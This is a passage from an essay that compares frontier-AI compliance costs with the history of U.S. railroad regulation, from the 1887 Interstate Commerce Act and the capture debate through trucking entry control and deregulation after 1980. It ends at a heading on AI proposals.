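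Even $10 million is only a tenth of the smallest budget in the table, and a company training at that scale would usually be below the $500 million revenue line and owe much less. A $1 billion budget growing 2.4-fold a year rises by about $2.4 million on the first day, as much as a year of compliance with all three state laws costs. In Schmalensee's model, a small cost can still keep out a rival that expected to barely break even, but a small rise in chip prices could stop such a company just as easily.

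Chips and research staff are larger obstacles to entry than compliance. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts accelerator chips at half to two-thirds of development cost and research staff at a quarter to a half, and a newcomer has to raise this money before it has a product to sell. Data are harder to price. The leading developers can learn from how customers use their products, and a newcomer can't easily buy that information. Johnson and colleagues suggest that limits on data sharing between businesses can favour large firms, so data rules might affect competition at the frontier more than reporting requirements would.

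The frontier laws do not bind start-ups that build on other companies' models. These start-ups pay for those laws only if their supplier passes on its costs, which would barely change a leading developer's prices. Their own compliance costs come from rules on privacy, hiring and automated decisions, and a few tens of thousands of dollars can matter to a firm that size. Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* describes a round table, sponsored by a start-up advocacy group, at which one founder called it "nearly impossible" to comply with every privacy law that applies. Another worried that regulators would let big companies use new frontier models first, a disadvantage that spending more on compliance would not remove.

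Delay could matter far more than paperwork for frontier developers too. If a developer has a year to earn back the $1 billion it spent on a model, a three-month licence review would cost it about $250 million in lost sales, roughly a hundred times the cost of complying with three similar state laws. The state frontier laws now in force do not require a licence.

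## Who wanted federal railroad regulation in 1887?

We can't tell who asked for a rule just by looking at whom its compliance costs hurt. People who argue that large companies seek out federal regulators often cite the railroads. In 1887 Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first major federal regulatory agency. For decades, most historians gave the orthodox account, that farmers and shippers (the people and businesses that sent goods by rail) had won the law against the railroads' resistance. In *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, the historian Gabriel Kolko (1965) gave the revisionist account, arguing that the railroads themselves had wanted the law. His book came out six years before Stigler's article on how industries acquire regulation.

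### Why a shorter trip could cost more

Several railroads competed for freight between large cities such as Chicago and New York, and they cut their rates close to the cost of running the trains. A small town usually had only one line, which faced no such pressure. Farmers and small-town merchants often paid more per mile as a result (Gillman, Graber and Whittington 2013, *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois*). Some paid more in total for a shorter trip. In a case that later reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the Wabash railroad charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry freight to New York from Peoria, Illinois, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer.

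The railroads had an economic defence. Much of their cost was fixed, including interest on the bonds that had financed the track. Any long-distance freight that brought in more than it cost to carry helped pay that interest, and local customers covered the rest.

In the early 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed laws to control railroad rates, known as the Granger laws after the Grange, a farmers' association. Wisconsin's Potter law went furthest, and its rates "proved quite unremunerative", according to an account in *The Effects of the Granger Acts*. The railroads sued and lost. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about Chicago grain warehouses, the Supreme Court held that government may control the prices of a business in which the public has an interest. The Court upheld the railroad laws at the same time, and it let states act even where their rules affected people in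 other states, as long as Congress had not legislated. But the railroads were already winning in the legislatures, and by 1878 Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin had all repealed their rate laws.

Railroads were also trying to stop undercutting one another. They formed pools, in which competing lines agreed to charge a common rate and divide the traffic or revenue. The best-known organiser was Albert Fink, who ran the pool for the lines between Chicago and the East Coast. Pools kept breaking down because each member could win business by secretly refunding part of the rate to a large shipper, a practice called rebating. Courts also would not enforce the agreements against members that did this.

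### The Court acts before Congress

Illinois had forbidden railroads to charge more for a shorter trip, and it sued the Wabash railroad over the Gilman rate. On 25 October 1886, in *Wabash, St. Louis & Pacific Railway Co. v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court ruled for the railroad by six votes to three. The Court treated state control of interstate rates as a "direct" burden on interstate commerce, which the Constitution leaves to Congress to regulate. States could still regulate trips that began and ended within their borders and impose safety rules on interstate trains.

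President Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act on 4 February 1887. It required interstate rates to be "reasonable and just". It banned rebates and charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions", though the new Interstate Commerce Commission could grant exemptions from the second ban. Railroads had to publish their rates and give ten days' notice of an increase. The Act also banned pools and made each day of a pool's existence a separate offence. Shippers could sue for damages or complain to the five commissioners, none of whom could work for a railroad or own its shares. The University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act* explains that the Commission could not enforce its own orders and had to go to federal court when a railroad refused to obey.

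The Interstate Commerce Act preempted no state rate law. The Supreme Court had ended state control over interstate rates more than three months earlier, and Congress filled the gap. The Act's first section excludes traffic wholly within one state, so Illinois could go on regulating a shipment from Peoria to Chicago. The Act even told the Commission to investigate complaints sent by state railroad commissions. Still, people often describe the Act as replacing conflicting state laws with a single federal one. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, for example, credits it with bringing consistency to "a hodgepodge of state laws".

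By January 1887, railroads were already free of state control over their interstate rates, and could have stayed free by persuading Congress to do nothing. Any claim about their motives has to account for this. The closest AI equivalent would be a court ruling that states may not regulate AI development because it is interstate commerce, one of the arguments that Trump's December 2025 order suggested to the Justice Department. A federal AI law passed after such a ruling would add rules where there were none, whereas the bills now before Congress would remove existing state rules.

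Historians disagree about how much the Wabash ruling had to do with the Act. A bill sponsored by Senator Shelby Cullom of Illinois had come to the Senate floor in April 1886, as Union College's *Interstate Commerce Act* recounts, and by the end of July both chambers had passed bills of their own. Kolko thought it largely incorrect to credit the ruling, since both chambers already wanted a law and disagreed only about its form. Others point out that the chambers had been deadlocked for years and agreed on a compromise within about six weeks of the decision. The two views are compatible. Until the ruling in October 1886, shippers had whatever protection their states gave them while Congress was deadlocked. The ruling ended that protection for interstate freight, which gave the shippers' side a reason to settle.

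### Farmers, merchants and oil producers

In the orthodox account, railroads abused their local monopolies, farmers organised against them, the states acted first, and the Court's ruling made a federal law necessary. Solon Buck's history of the Granger movement and I. L. Sharfman's five volumes on the Commission, published in the 1930s, are standard statements of this account.

Later historians still credited the railroads' customers with winning the law, but disagreed about which customers. Lee Benson argued in 1955 that New York merchants, who were losing trade to rival ports because of the railroads' rates, did more than farmers to bring about federal regulation. The evidence from Congress does not fit this well. In 1884 Abram Hewitt, a New York Democrat, told the House that the bill it was debating would paralyse the port's business. In July 1886 only 18% of voting House members from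 New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware sided with the stricter bill. New York merchants may have wanted some federal commission, but their representatives resisted the version that worried the railroads most.

In 1957, Gerald Nash traced the Interstate Commerce Act to independent oil producers in Pennsylvania. Railroads gave Standard Oil rebates that smaller producers could not get, and in 1876 a Pittsburgh congressman, James Hopkins, introduced a bill on the producers' behalf to outlaw rebates. The bill died in committee. A second followed in 1878, and nearly 15,000 people signed petitions for it. John Reagan of Texas, who chaired the House Commerce Committee, then added a ban on pools and spent the next eight years trying to get a bill of this kind through both chambers.

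### Kolko's case

Kolko argued that railroads needed someone with legal power to enforce agreed prices because their pools had failed to do so. He concluded that the railroads were the "most important single advocates" of federal regulation between 1877 and 1916, ahead of farmers and shippers.

Kolko's evidence came largely from railroad executives' letters, articles and testimony. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard retells Kolko's argument and collects many of the quotations in *The Progressive Era*, published by the Mises Institute. In an 1876 letter, Fink doubted that companies would cooperate voluntarily and thought some "governmental supervision and authority" might be needed. The next year John Wright, a director of the Pennsylvania Railroad, wanted the federal government to fix rates and enforce them with criminal penalties. George Blanchard, who headed the Erie, called in 1884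 for a national commission that would "cooperate with and not oppose" the pools. Dozens of railroad men testified in Senate hearings in 1885, and all but one endorsed at least the principle of federal regulation.

The most specific proposal, which Fink made to the Senate in 1879, would have created a railroad cartel enforced by the government. Competing railroads would agree on joint rates and submit them to a federal commission of experts. Rates the commission approved would become "the law of the land". Arbitrators would settle disputes between railroads, and federal courts would enforce the results.

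Kolko also argued that the railroads had reason to help the smaller oil producers get rebates banned, because they disliked paying rebates to Standard Oil. A lawyer for the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad apparently wrote the producers' measure, the Hopkins bill. Kolko admitted that the railroads had not deliberately started the movement for federal regulation and could not have passed a law without shippers. But he thought shippers were so divided that the railroads could always find some to speak for the law the railroads wanted.

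Executives who wanted a federal regulator also cared about who would run it. Charles Francis Adams, who had chaired the Massachusetts railroad commission and later became president of the Union Pacific, drafted rival bills that would have legalised pools under a commission. He told a Massachusetts congressman that the law's wording hardly mattered, because "everything depends upon the men" who would administer it.

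### What the railroads asked for and what they got

Most of these quotations show that railroad leaders wanted a particular kind of federal regulation, but not that Congress passed it. One of the most striking comes from John Green, vice president of the Pennsylvania Railroad, who told a House committee in 1884 that most railroads would be delighted to have a commission set their rates, provided the rates guaranteed them a 6% dividend. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because few industries would turn down such a guarantee and Congress never offered it.

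The table sets the railroad leaders' demands beside Reagan's House bill and the final Act.

| Subject | Railroad leaders | Reagan's bill | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools | legal, with government enforcement | banned | banned |
| Enforcement | a federal commission | the courts | a commission that needed the courts |
| Rebates | banned | banned | banned |
| Higher charge for a shorter trip | allowed | banned | banned in similar circumstances, with exemptions |

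The railroads got their commission and the ban on rebates, but they lost on pools, the most important item by Kolko's own argument. Reagan conceded nearly everything else to the Senate to keep the ban on pools. Several years later, Blanchard was still campaigning for the government to support them. The title page of his pamphlet *Railway Pools* carries an 1891 remark by Augustus Schoonmaker, one of the first commissioners, that 90% of the railroads' efforts to regulate themselves went to waste "because the Government withholds its sanction". If the railroads had written the law to protect their pools, they would have had no reason to complain that the government withheld its support.

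As Kolko's supporters can point out, the railroads preferred the Senate's vaguer bill to Reagan's and got most of it. But that makes them a party to a compromise, a smaller role than Kolko gave them. It also doesn't explain why they took part, since an industry that expects Congress to act will usually support the mildest bill on offer, even if it would have preferred no bill.

### Did the railroads fear the states?

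Kolko argued that the railroads wanted federal regulation partly because they thought state regulation was punitive and harder to influence, according to Harbeson (1967), a critique that took its title, *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, from Kolko's book. A state also could not control the rate for a whole trip across several states. This part of the case most resembles the argument over AI.

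The railroads' wish to escape state regulation is a weak explanation of the 1887 law. Three of the four Granger states had repealed their rate laws a decade earlier. The commissions in New England and New York could only investigate and publicise, and some railroad men liked them. Chauncey Depew, a lawyer for the New York Central, became convinced that such commissions protected the railroads as well as the public. The Supreme Court had also barred states from regulating interstate rates before Congress voted.

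Railroads did worry about state control of trips within a state, but the Act gave them no relief from it. Phenomenal World's *Developmental Tracks* (2025) quotes the president of the Chicago and Alton railroad complaining in 1889 that railroads could not operate under state commissioners who aimed to give people whatever service they demanded at whatever price they were willing to pay. Kolko is more persuasive on the years before 1916, when executives compared the federal Commission with active state legislatures and preferred the Commission. They could not have made that comparison when the Act passed, because the Commission did not exist yet.

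### Objections from Harbeson and Purcell

Harbeson, an economist, defended the older view that regulation served the public, and objected to treating the railroads' gains as the public's losses. When a 1903 law cut back secret discounts, railroads earned more per ton carried, but in his view nobody had shown that published rates rose significantly or that profits became unreasonable. Ending the discounts could help both the railroads that gave them and the small shippers who never received any.

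Edward Purcell, in another 1967 article, studied businessmen's views of the Act and found no single interest behind it. Merchants, manufacturers, oil producers and some railroad men all felt threatened by the new national economy, and each group wanted federal help against whoever was threatening it. Purcell's account explains why historians credited the law to different groups, because Benson, Nash and Kolko each followed a different one through the records. But a list of interested groups does not predict which of them would prevail on a disputed clause.

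### A bargain that helped both railroads and small towns

Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989), in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice*, distinguished short-haul shippers, who depended on one railroad, from long-haul shippers, who could choose among several. They concluded that the Interstate Commerce Act was a bargain between railroads and short-haul shippers, which Congress reached because the two chambers, and the committees that could block a bill, represented different interests.

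The bargain depended on the rule against charging more for a shorter trip, which helped small towns such as Gilman. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, a 1987 working paper, shows mathematically how the rule could also help the railroads. Suppose a railroad carries 1,000 tons of long-distance freight and 1,000 tons of local freight, all at $15 a ton, and each ton costs $9 to move. By cutting its long-distance rate to $14, it could win 300 more tons from a rival. It would lose $1,000 on the long-distance freight it already carried and make 300 × $5 = $1,500 on the new freight, for a gain of $500. Under the rule, it would have to lower its local rate to $14 as well. If local traffic stayed the same, that would cost another $1,000, turning the $500 gain into a $500 loss.

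The rule therefore made price wars less attractive even without a pool. Local rates would fall, long-distance rates would tend to rise, and the railroads' total profits could rise or fall. A law that an industry's customers had demanded, and that banned the industry's cartels, could still raise its profits.

### What the stock market expected

If the Act helped railroads, investors should have bid up their shares when it became likely. The working paper tested this with monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 for five groups of railroads and one group of coal mining companies, which represented short-haul shippers. After adjusting for changes in the market, prices and business activity, it looked for unusual gains in October and November 1886, around the Wabash ruling, and in April and May 1887, when the Commission began to interpret the short-haul rule.

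Over the two periods together, shares in coal companies gained 15.8%, southern railroads 13.1% and the lines between Chicago and the East Coast 11.0%. The other three groups of railroads gained between 2.3% and 4.6%, too little to distinguish from chance. Railroads with higher returns on their capital, which the three economists took as a sign of local monopolies, gained more. Railroads whose pools had been failing gained no more than others, which counts against Kolko's view that they needed government help the most. But the comparison uses three characteristics to explain the gains of only five groups of railroads, so it proves little.

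The choice of October 1886 causes a larger problem. The Wabash ruling made a federal law more likely, but it also freed railroads from state control over interstate rates, and either change could have raised their shares. Southern railroads made 10.0 points of their 13.1% gain around the ruling, before Congress had passed anything, so their investors may have been responding to the end of state control. Coal shares don't settle the matter, because railroads owned some of the largest coal companies and their profits were linked. The three economists later reported that the Commission's early interpretations of the short-haul rule had taken back some of the railroads' gains, which does not fit the theory that the rule produced those gains.

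Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, found that the Act significantly raised railroad share prices, and that the shares fell in the 1890s when courts sharply restricted the Commission's powers. Prager read both results as support for the revisionists. The second is stronger evidence, because investors should have welcomed the Commission's defeats if it had been a burden.

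The first result may have another explanation, because share prices respond to surprises. Suppose a railroad is worth $100 a share with no federal law, $95 under a mild law and $80 under a harsh one. If investors think no law and a harsh law are equally likely, they will pay $90. If Congress then passes the mild law, the price rises to $95, even though the law has reduced the railroad's value by $5 a share. Railroad investors in 1886 had reason to fear Reagan's bill, so their shares may have gained when the compromise passed only because it was milder than they had feared.

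Dating such surprises is also difficult. *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (Binder 1985) examined twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that share-price tests had "surprisingly little ability" to detect their effects, mainly because investors usually anticipated the formal announcements. This makes a small or missing effect hard to interpret, but it does not explain away a large one. Even a certain gain would show only that railroads benefited from the law. The letters and votes are the relevant evidence on whether they had campaigned for it.

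### Who voted for it

Gilligan and colleagues tested their account of the bargain on two House votes. On 30 July 1886 the House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's, and on 21 January 1887 it passed the compromise by 219 votes to 41. The researchers tried to explain how members voted using measures such as railroad capital, returns on railroad investment and the value of farmland.

Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, reran the analysis and added each member's position on two scales, based on his votes on every subject throughout his career, often about 900 votes. The main scale ran from hostility to large corporations to support for them, and members' positions on it almost exactly matched how often they sided with the majority of southern Democrats. The table shows how many members' votes each method classified correctly.

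| Method | Reagan's bill against Cullom's | Final passage |
|---|---|---|
| Assume everyone voted with the majority | 56% | 83% |
| Economic measures | 81% | 82% |
| General voting record | 92% | 84% |
| Both together | 96% | 84% |

The economic measures helped a good deal in predicting the close vote, but members' general voting records helped more. On final passage, neither method predicted much better than assuming that everybody voted yes. That vote is weak evidence of who wanted the law, because members who disliked the compromise for opposite reasons could both vote against it, and many others joined the winning side. Members from states with more railroad capital and higher railroad returns were less likely to vote for the compromise, contrary to the bargain theory, under which railroads should have favoured it.

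Poole and Rosenthal found that the Act's most reliable supporters were from the South. Members from the former Confederacy backed Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 57 votes to 4, and the bill would have lost without them. The main opposition came from New England. Benson had been puzzled that a Texan led the campaign, and Kolko said nothing about the South's broad support. Northern investors had been taking control of southern railroads since the Civil War, so a vote against the railroads was also a vote to bring money back from the North. According to Kolko, the South had the only pool that worked in the decade before the Act. Southern representatives were attacking a cartel that was charging their constituents. This fits the orthodox account better than the revisionist one, though with southerners in place of midwestern farmers.

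The voting scales predict votes from other votes, so they show who voted together but not why. A southerner's hostility to corporations might have come from his district's economic interests. Poole and Rosenthal reply that districts often changed parties while their economies stayed much the same, and that a new member from the other party would usually have voted differently on railroads. Race also affected the coalitions. Some of the votes that most sharply divided the House on the railroad bill in December 1884 were about segregating passengers, although votes a few weeks later on creating a commission divided it in much the same way. The study also covers only the House, while the commission came from the Senate, where railroad interests were stronger.

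### Where historians now stand

More recent work again credits farmers with the push for regulation. Elizabeth Sanders's *Roots of Reform* (1999) argues that representatives of farming regions in the South and West drove most of the economic legislation of the period. On her account, they wanted clear prohibitions that shippers could enforce in court, while members from the industrial Northeast preferred a commission with discretion. The Act combined the two. Her account matches the House votes and explains why railroad executives spoke so warmly of commissions, which were the alternative to Reagan's bill.

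According to *Developmental Tracks*, farmers wanted more than cheap freight. It quotes an Iowa farmer who told the Senate committee that railroads seemed to want "to keep us producers of raw material". High local rates on coal and timber made it hard to start factories in Iowa, while eastern manufacturers could ship their goods there cheaply. The essay's other witnesses include a St Paul trader and a Des Moines machinist, so its evidence points to a regional alliance of farmers and small businesses as much as to a farmers' movement.

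In 2013, William Novak criticized capture history as a whole. He argued that writers after Kolko had turned a few episodes into a general rule and had imagined an age of free markets before federal agencies appeared. American states had regulated roads, ferries, warehouses and railroads for generations, often despite determined resistance from the owners. A history that begins with executives asking Washington for help leaves out the decades they spent fighting the states in court. Novak's objection doesn't refute Kolko's evidence about particular railroad leaders, and Fink plainly wanted a government-run cartel.

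Few historians now fully accept either account. Most treat the Act as a compromise among several interests and disagree about how much influence each had. The strongest remaining argument for Kolko's view is that a commission with vague powers may have given the railroads in practice what Congress had refused them in law. If so, they could have lost the vote on pools and still benefited overall.

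## Did federal regulation protect the railroads from competition?

Most of the protection from competition came after 1920, and truckers gained more from it than railroads did. The early Interstate Commerce Commission was too weak to protect anyone for long, and from 1906 to 1917 a stronger Commission held rates down while the railroads pleaded for increases. Many writers nonetheless think that the Commission ended up restricting competition, as the pools banned by the 1887 Act had done. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), for example, quotes the economist Randall Holcombe's view that the Commission essentially "cartelized the industry".

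### Published rates and the eastern cartel

From 1880 the railroads between Chicago and the East Coast fixed their rates through a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee. Using weekly data from 1880 to 1886, Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, found that prices switched between agreed and competitive levels because the agreement kept breaking down, rather than simply following demand and costs.

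The 1887 Act's requirement that railroads publish their rates could have helped a cartel hold together. Suppose a railroad gains $10,000 a week by secretly undercutting the agreed rate, and loses $60,000 in the price war that follows when its rivals find out. If they take ten weeks to notice, it gains $40,000 overall. If publication reveals the lower rate within a week, it loses $50,000 and has no reason to undercut the agreed rate.

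The economist Paul MacAvoy studied these cartels up to 1900 in a 1965 book. *The Uncertain Welfare Effects of Railroad Competition and Railroad Regulation, 1870-1900* (Priest, 2016) credits the book with detecting and measuring cheating on the agreed prices. MacAvoy sided with the revisionists, whose main evidence, as Gilligan and colleagues summarise it, is that long-haul rates were higher and steadier after the Act. In 1980 Thomas Ulen described the long-haul cartels as only partly successful, and in 1983 he challenged the theory behind the revisionists' tests. He and other critics argued that busier trade or other parts of the Act could have raised long-haul rates without helping the cartels. The obvious candidate is the rule against charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one, since it made price wars costlier for each railroad acting alone.

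Higher rates on some routes also do not prove that the public lost overall. An earlier study by Robert Spann and Edward Erickson calculated that early regulation did more harm than good. In *The Costs and Benefits of Early Regulation of the Railroads*, Zerbe (1980) found errors in that calculation and redid it with the same data. He found a net benefit in 70% of the versions he tried. In his version of the original study's central case, both the railroads and their customers gained.

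### What the courts left of the Commission

The courts soon limited any help the Commission gave the cartels. *The Trans-Missouri Case* (Landry and Stone, 2003) explains that railroads learned to hold back evidence from the Commission and produce it for the first time on appeal. As a result, judges overturned many of the Commission's orders.

In 1897 three Supreme Court decisions barred railroads from setting rates jointly and left the Commission with little power over rates. In March the Court ruled five to four that the Trans-Missouri Freight Association, through which western railroads set rates jointly, violated the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890. The railroads had openly filed their agreement with the Commission. In May the Court held that the Commission could not set rates and could only order a railroad to stop charging an unlawful one. Later that year it greatly weakened the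 short-haul rule by letting railroads charge less for the longer trip when they faced competition at the more distant city.

The ruling against joint rates changed little in practice. In its 1901 report, the Commission wrote that the antitrust decisions had "produced no practical effect upon the railway operations of the country" (quoted in Carlton and Picker 2014, *Antitrust and Regulation*). The associations still existed. The Commission added that enforcing the antitrust law was not its business, and that it was hard to see how the railroads could operate without concerted action. This is some of the best evidence for capture in the early period, since a regulator was defending price agreements that the Supreme Court had outlawed. But the Commission could not enforce those agreements, as Albert Fink and other railroad leaders had wanted a federal commission to do.

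### Three laws that gave the Commission power

The Elkins Act of 1903 let the Commission go to federal court on its own initiative when a railroad charged less than its published rate. Until then it had needed a petition from an injured party. Railroads backed the law because large shippers could demand secret rebates, and a government-enforced ban saved the railroads that money. They had welcomed the idea of such a ban as early as 1878, according to the Mises Institute's history.

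The Elkins Act protected small shippers from favouritism, but it also stopped railroads from winning customers with secret discounts. According to Marquette Law School, Congress copied the rule into the Communications Act of 1934, which required AT&T to charge exactly the rates it had filed with the government.

Railroads liked the next two laws much less. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the Commission set a maximum rate after finding the existing rate unjust. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 let it suspend a proposed increase while it investigated, and made the railroad prove that the increase was reasonable. Mann-Elkins also created a Commerce Court of five federal judges to hear appeals. The court often overturned Commission orders that favored shippers, and became so unpopular that Congress abolished it at the end of 1913. Carlton and Picker see its quick abolition as a sign of the shippers' political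 strength.

### Did the Commission starve the railroads?

In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), the historian Albro Martin argued that the stronger Commission ruined the industry it regulated. Reason's *Back on Track* (1992), a sympathetic account by the head of a rail-services company, sets out the argument. Congress restricted rates just as general prices began to rise after thirty quiet years. Railroads had been rebuilding their lines since 1897 but stopped when earnings fell. Edward Harriman, who controlled the Union Pacific, advised his fellow directors to cut back on improvements and pay larger dividends, because otherwise "the government will take it away from us". When the First World War brought a surge of traffic, the neglected network became congested and the government took it over.

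The clearest test came in 1910, when the eastern railroads asked for a 10% increase in all freight rates. Louis Brandeis, the shippers' lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, conceded that the railroads needed more money but claimed that "scientific management" could save them $1 million a day. According to *Killing the Railroads*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of an article by Phillip Longman, this claim had no basis. The Interstate Commerce Commission still refused the increase.

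Figures in Schiffman's *Political-Legal Institutions and the Railroad Financing Mix, 1885-1929* (2001) fit Martin's account. The table shows average yearly growth for all American railroads.

| | 1900–09 | 1910–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating revenue | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Net income | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Long-term debt | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| Money raised by selling shares | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Dividends | 9.7% | −2.8% |

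Between 1910 and 1916, average railroad rates fell by 0.34% a year while general prices rose by 4.8% a year. Over the six years, this reduced the purchasing power of railroad rates by about a quarter, though much of the drop came in 1916, when prices jumped 17.6%. Schiffman calculates that railroads would have paid significantly higher dividends if rates had kept up with inflation. Because railroads could not pay those higher dividends, investors had little reason to buy new railroad shares.

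Martin's argument has drawn two main replies. McCraw (1975), in *Regulation in America*, calls it a fallacy to blame the Commission for the railroads' long decline, because competition from trucks, cars, electric railways and airlines was a much stronger cause. This is persuasive for the 1920s and later but explains less about the years before 1917, when trucks carried little long-distance freight.

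The other reply is that the squeeze had several causes. Cunningham (1929), in *Transportation*, reports that the railroads' net operating income fell from $805 million in the 1910 fiscal year to $679 million in 1915, and that most companies could no longer build ahead of demand. He blames the Commission's reluctance to raise rates, but also higher wages, more expensive materials and slower growth in traffic. In 1916, war orders filled the trains and income jumped to $1,058 million, the best return on investment that American railroads had ever had. The Commission was no more generous with rates that year. According to Financial History, freight grew by 32% but revenue by only 17%, partly because the Commission had refused some increases and ordered some cuts. So the same rates that had looked ruinous were profitable once the trains were full. Cunningham adds that railroads still struggled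 to raise capital, because industrial companies offered investors more.

Martin probably overstated how much of the decline the Commission caused, but the decision itself matters more for the theory of capture. American Heritage's *RIP ICC* holds that the railroads quickly learned to manipulate the strengthened Commission, yet it refused them what they wanted most. The shippers were also a concentrated and well-represented group, and in those years they had more influence over the Commission than the railroads did.

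Regulation can protect an industry's leaders even when the regulator resists the industry. Fred Underwood, president of the Erie Railroad, began rebuilding his line in 1905 to make it the leading fast freight route between Chicago and New York. According to Reason, the New York Central and the Pennsylvania would have survived under any rates, while a financial panic and the Mann-Elkins Act ended the Erie's plans and left it a permanently weak competitor. The Commission did not intend to help the Erie's larger rivals, but a ceiling on rates did the most damage to the company that still had to raise money to catch up.

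### How federal rates displaced state rates

The 1887 Act left each state to regulate rail trips within its borders. Some states set low local rates and, as Carlton and Picker describe, counted on interstate customers to keep the railroads solvent. Local and interstate trips used the same tracks, so a rate cut in one place put upward pressure on rates elsewhere.

In the Minnesota Rate Cases of 1913, railroad shareholders argued that Minnesota's cuts to its local rates in effect regulated interstate trade. A town just across the border would lose business if freight to it cost much more than freight to nearby Minnesota towns, so the railroads had to cut interstate rates to match. The Supreme Court accepted that the effect was real but upheld the state's power to set local rates, because Congress had not used its own power over them.

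A year later the Court reached a different result in a case about Shreveport, a Louisiana city that competed with Dallas and Houston to supply towns in east Texas. Sending wagons 148 miles from Dallas to Marshall, Texas, cost about 37 cents per hundred pounds. Sending them 42 miles from Shreveport to Marshall cost 56 cents. Texas had set the Dallas rate, while the Shreveport rate was interstate. Louisiana's railroad commission complained to the federal Commission, which ordered the railroads to end the difference and allowed them to do it by raising their Texas rates above the state's limit. The Court upheld the order, reasoning that Congress's power to protect interstate trade let it control local rates that injured that trade.

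In the Shreveport case, an example of conflict preemption, the federal order displaced Texas rates only where they put out-of-state merchants at a disadvantage. Those merchants had asked for the order, and the railroads fought it in court even though it let them charge more. The case for preemption is strongest when a state favours its own residents at outsiders' expense, as Texas did. California's SB 53 does not fit this pattern well, because its heaviest duties fall mostly on companies based in California.

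### From price ceilings to entry control

The government returned the railroads to their owners in 1920, and the Transportation Act of that year changed the Commission's purpose. The Commission now had to set rates that would give the railroads as a group "a fair return" on the value of their property. It could fix minimum rates as well as maximum ones, raise local rates that states had set too low, and authorise pools. No railroad could build a new line or abandon an old one without its approval. Fink's proposal of 1879 had largely become law, though the Act also required a railroad that earned more than 6% to give up half the excess, which Fink had not proposed.

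Entry control did little for the railroads, because nobody was trying to enter. By Cunningham's figures, the country had 259,941 miles of railroad route in 1920 and 259,639 in 1927. The new competitors were trucks, and the 1920 Act did not cover them. Controls on exit did affect the railroads, by forcing them to keep running lines that lost money.

The Interstate Commerce Commission's approval was more valuable to telephone companies than to railroads. In 1913, AT&T had settled an antitrust dispute by promising to stop buying competing companies. A 1921 law let the Commission approve telephone mergers, and its approval stopped the antitrust authorities from objecting. AT&T could now seek approval from a friendlier agency. Over thirteen years, the Commission approved 271 of the 274 acquisitions that AT&T proposed, according to Carlton and Picker.

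The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 extended entry control to trucking, partly to shield the railroads. A trucking company now needed a certificate that named the goods it could carry and the routes it could use. Companies already operating in June 1935 could keep their routes. Newcomers had to show that the public needed their service, and existing carriers could argue at the hearing that it did not. These rules explain how the number of licensed truckers could fall by a quarter between 1944 and 1959 while freight boomed, as Stigler reported. Carlton and Picker cite estimates that regulation raised trucking employees' wages by 30% or more, and that this premium accounted for most of the industry's gain.

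Regulation did not protect the railroads from trucks for long. Truckers took the valuable manufactured goods on which railroads made their best profits, and railroads could not easily respond by cutting prices. In 1961 the Southern Railway developed a grain car four times the usual size that would cut costs by 60%. The Commission refused to allow it, saying it would hurt competitors, and the railroad needed four years of litigation to win. Congress had reversed the Trans-Missouri ruling in 1948 with a law that let railroads set rates jointly, without fear of antitrust suits, as long as the Commission approved.

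Federal regulation did not make the railroads rich. By the 1970s much of the network in the industrial north-east was bankrupt. Meyer and Morton's *The U.S. Railroad Industry in the Post-World War II Period* puts the return on investment at about 3.6% a year even in the "prosperous" south and west. Entry control protected railroads only from other railroads, but the competition that hurt them came from a different technology.

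### Rates and entry after 1980

In 1980 Congress largely dismantled the regulatory system. The Staggers Act freed nearly two-thirds of railroad rates from the Commission's rate caps, according to a review of the early results by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A second law opened interstate trucking to new companies. If entry control had been protecting existing truckers, prices should then have fallen and new companies should have entered the market.

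After deregulation, trucking gained firms in one part of the market and lost them in another. The number of certified carriers more than doubled during the 1980s, from about 18,000 to about 40,000. Most newcomers hauled full loads straight from one place to another, which takes little more than a truck. Companies that combine small shipments need a network of depots, and the number of these companies fell from around 600 in the late 1970s to 135 by the early 1990s. Carlton and Picker conclude that regulation had kept too many of them in business, and that they had been earning extra profits, which then disappeared. The licences had protected the existing firms in this part of the market without making it concentrated.

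Mergers cut the number of large railroads from 36 in 1978 to 7 in 2002, and the companies abandoned about a third of their track. Even so, a 1990 government study cited in an FTC report on deregulation found that rates had fallen about 22% after inflation in ten years and that service had improved. The FTC report also cites an estimate that deregulating rail and trucking was worth more than $16 billion a year to consumers, in 1988 dollars. But shippers served by only one railroad lost much of their protection and now pay substantially more than shippers who have a choice.

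Congress gave the power to approve railroad mergers to the Surface Transportation Board, the Commission's successor, rather than to the Justice Department. The board approved several large mergers that the department opposed. Carlton and Picker think Congress's choice was deliberate, because the railroads and other supporters of deregulation expected mergers that would raise rates and wanted a regulator that would allow them.

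States could still regulate trucking within their borders until 1994, which allows a rare comparison between states with different rules. Rates for small shipments were more than 20% higher in states that controlled entry and about 12% higher in states that exempted truckers from antitrust law, while rate control added only about 5%. For full loads, only rate control had a clear effect, raising rates by more than 32%. Congress then barred states from regulating trucking rates, except those of moving companies, and set no federal rates in their place, though states kept their power over truck safety. This preemption removed a barrier to competition because the state laws it displaced were themselves barriers.

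### Which of these features do AI proposals share?

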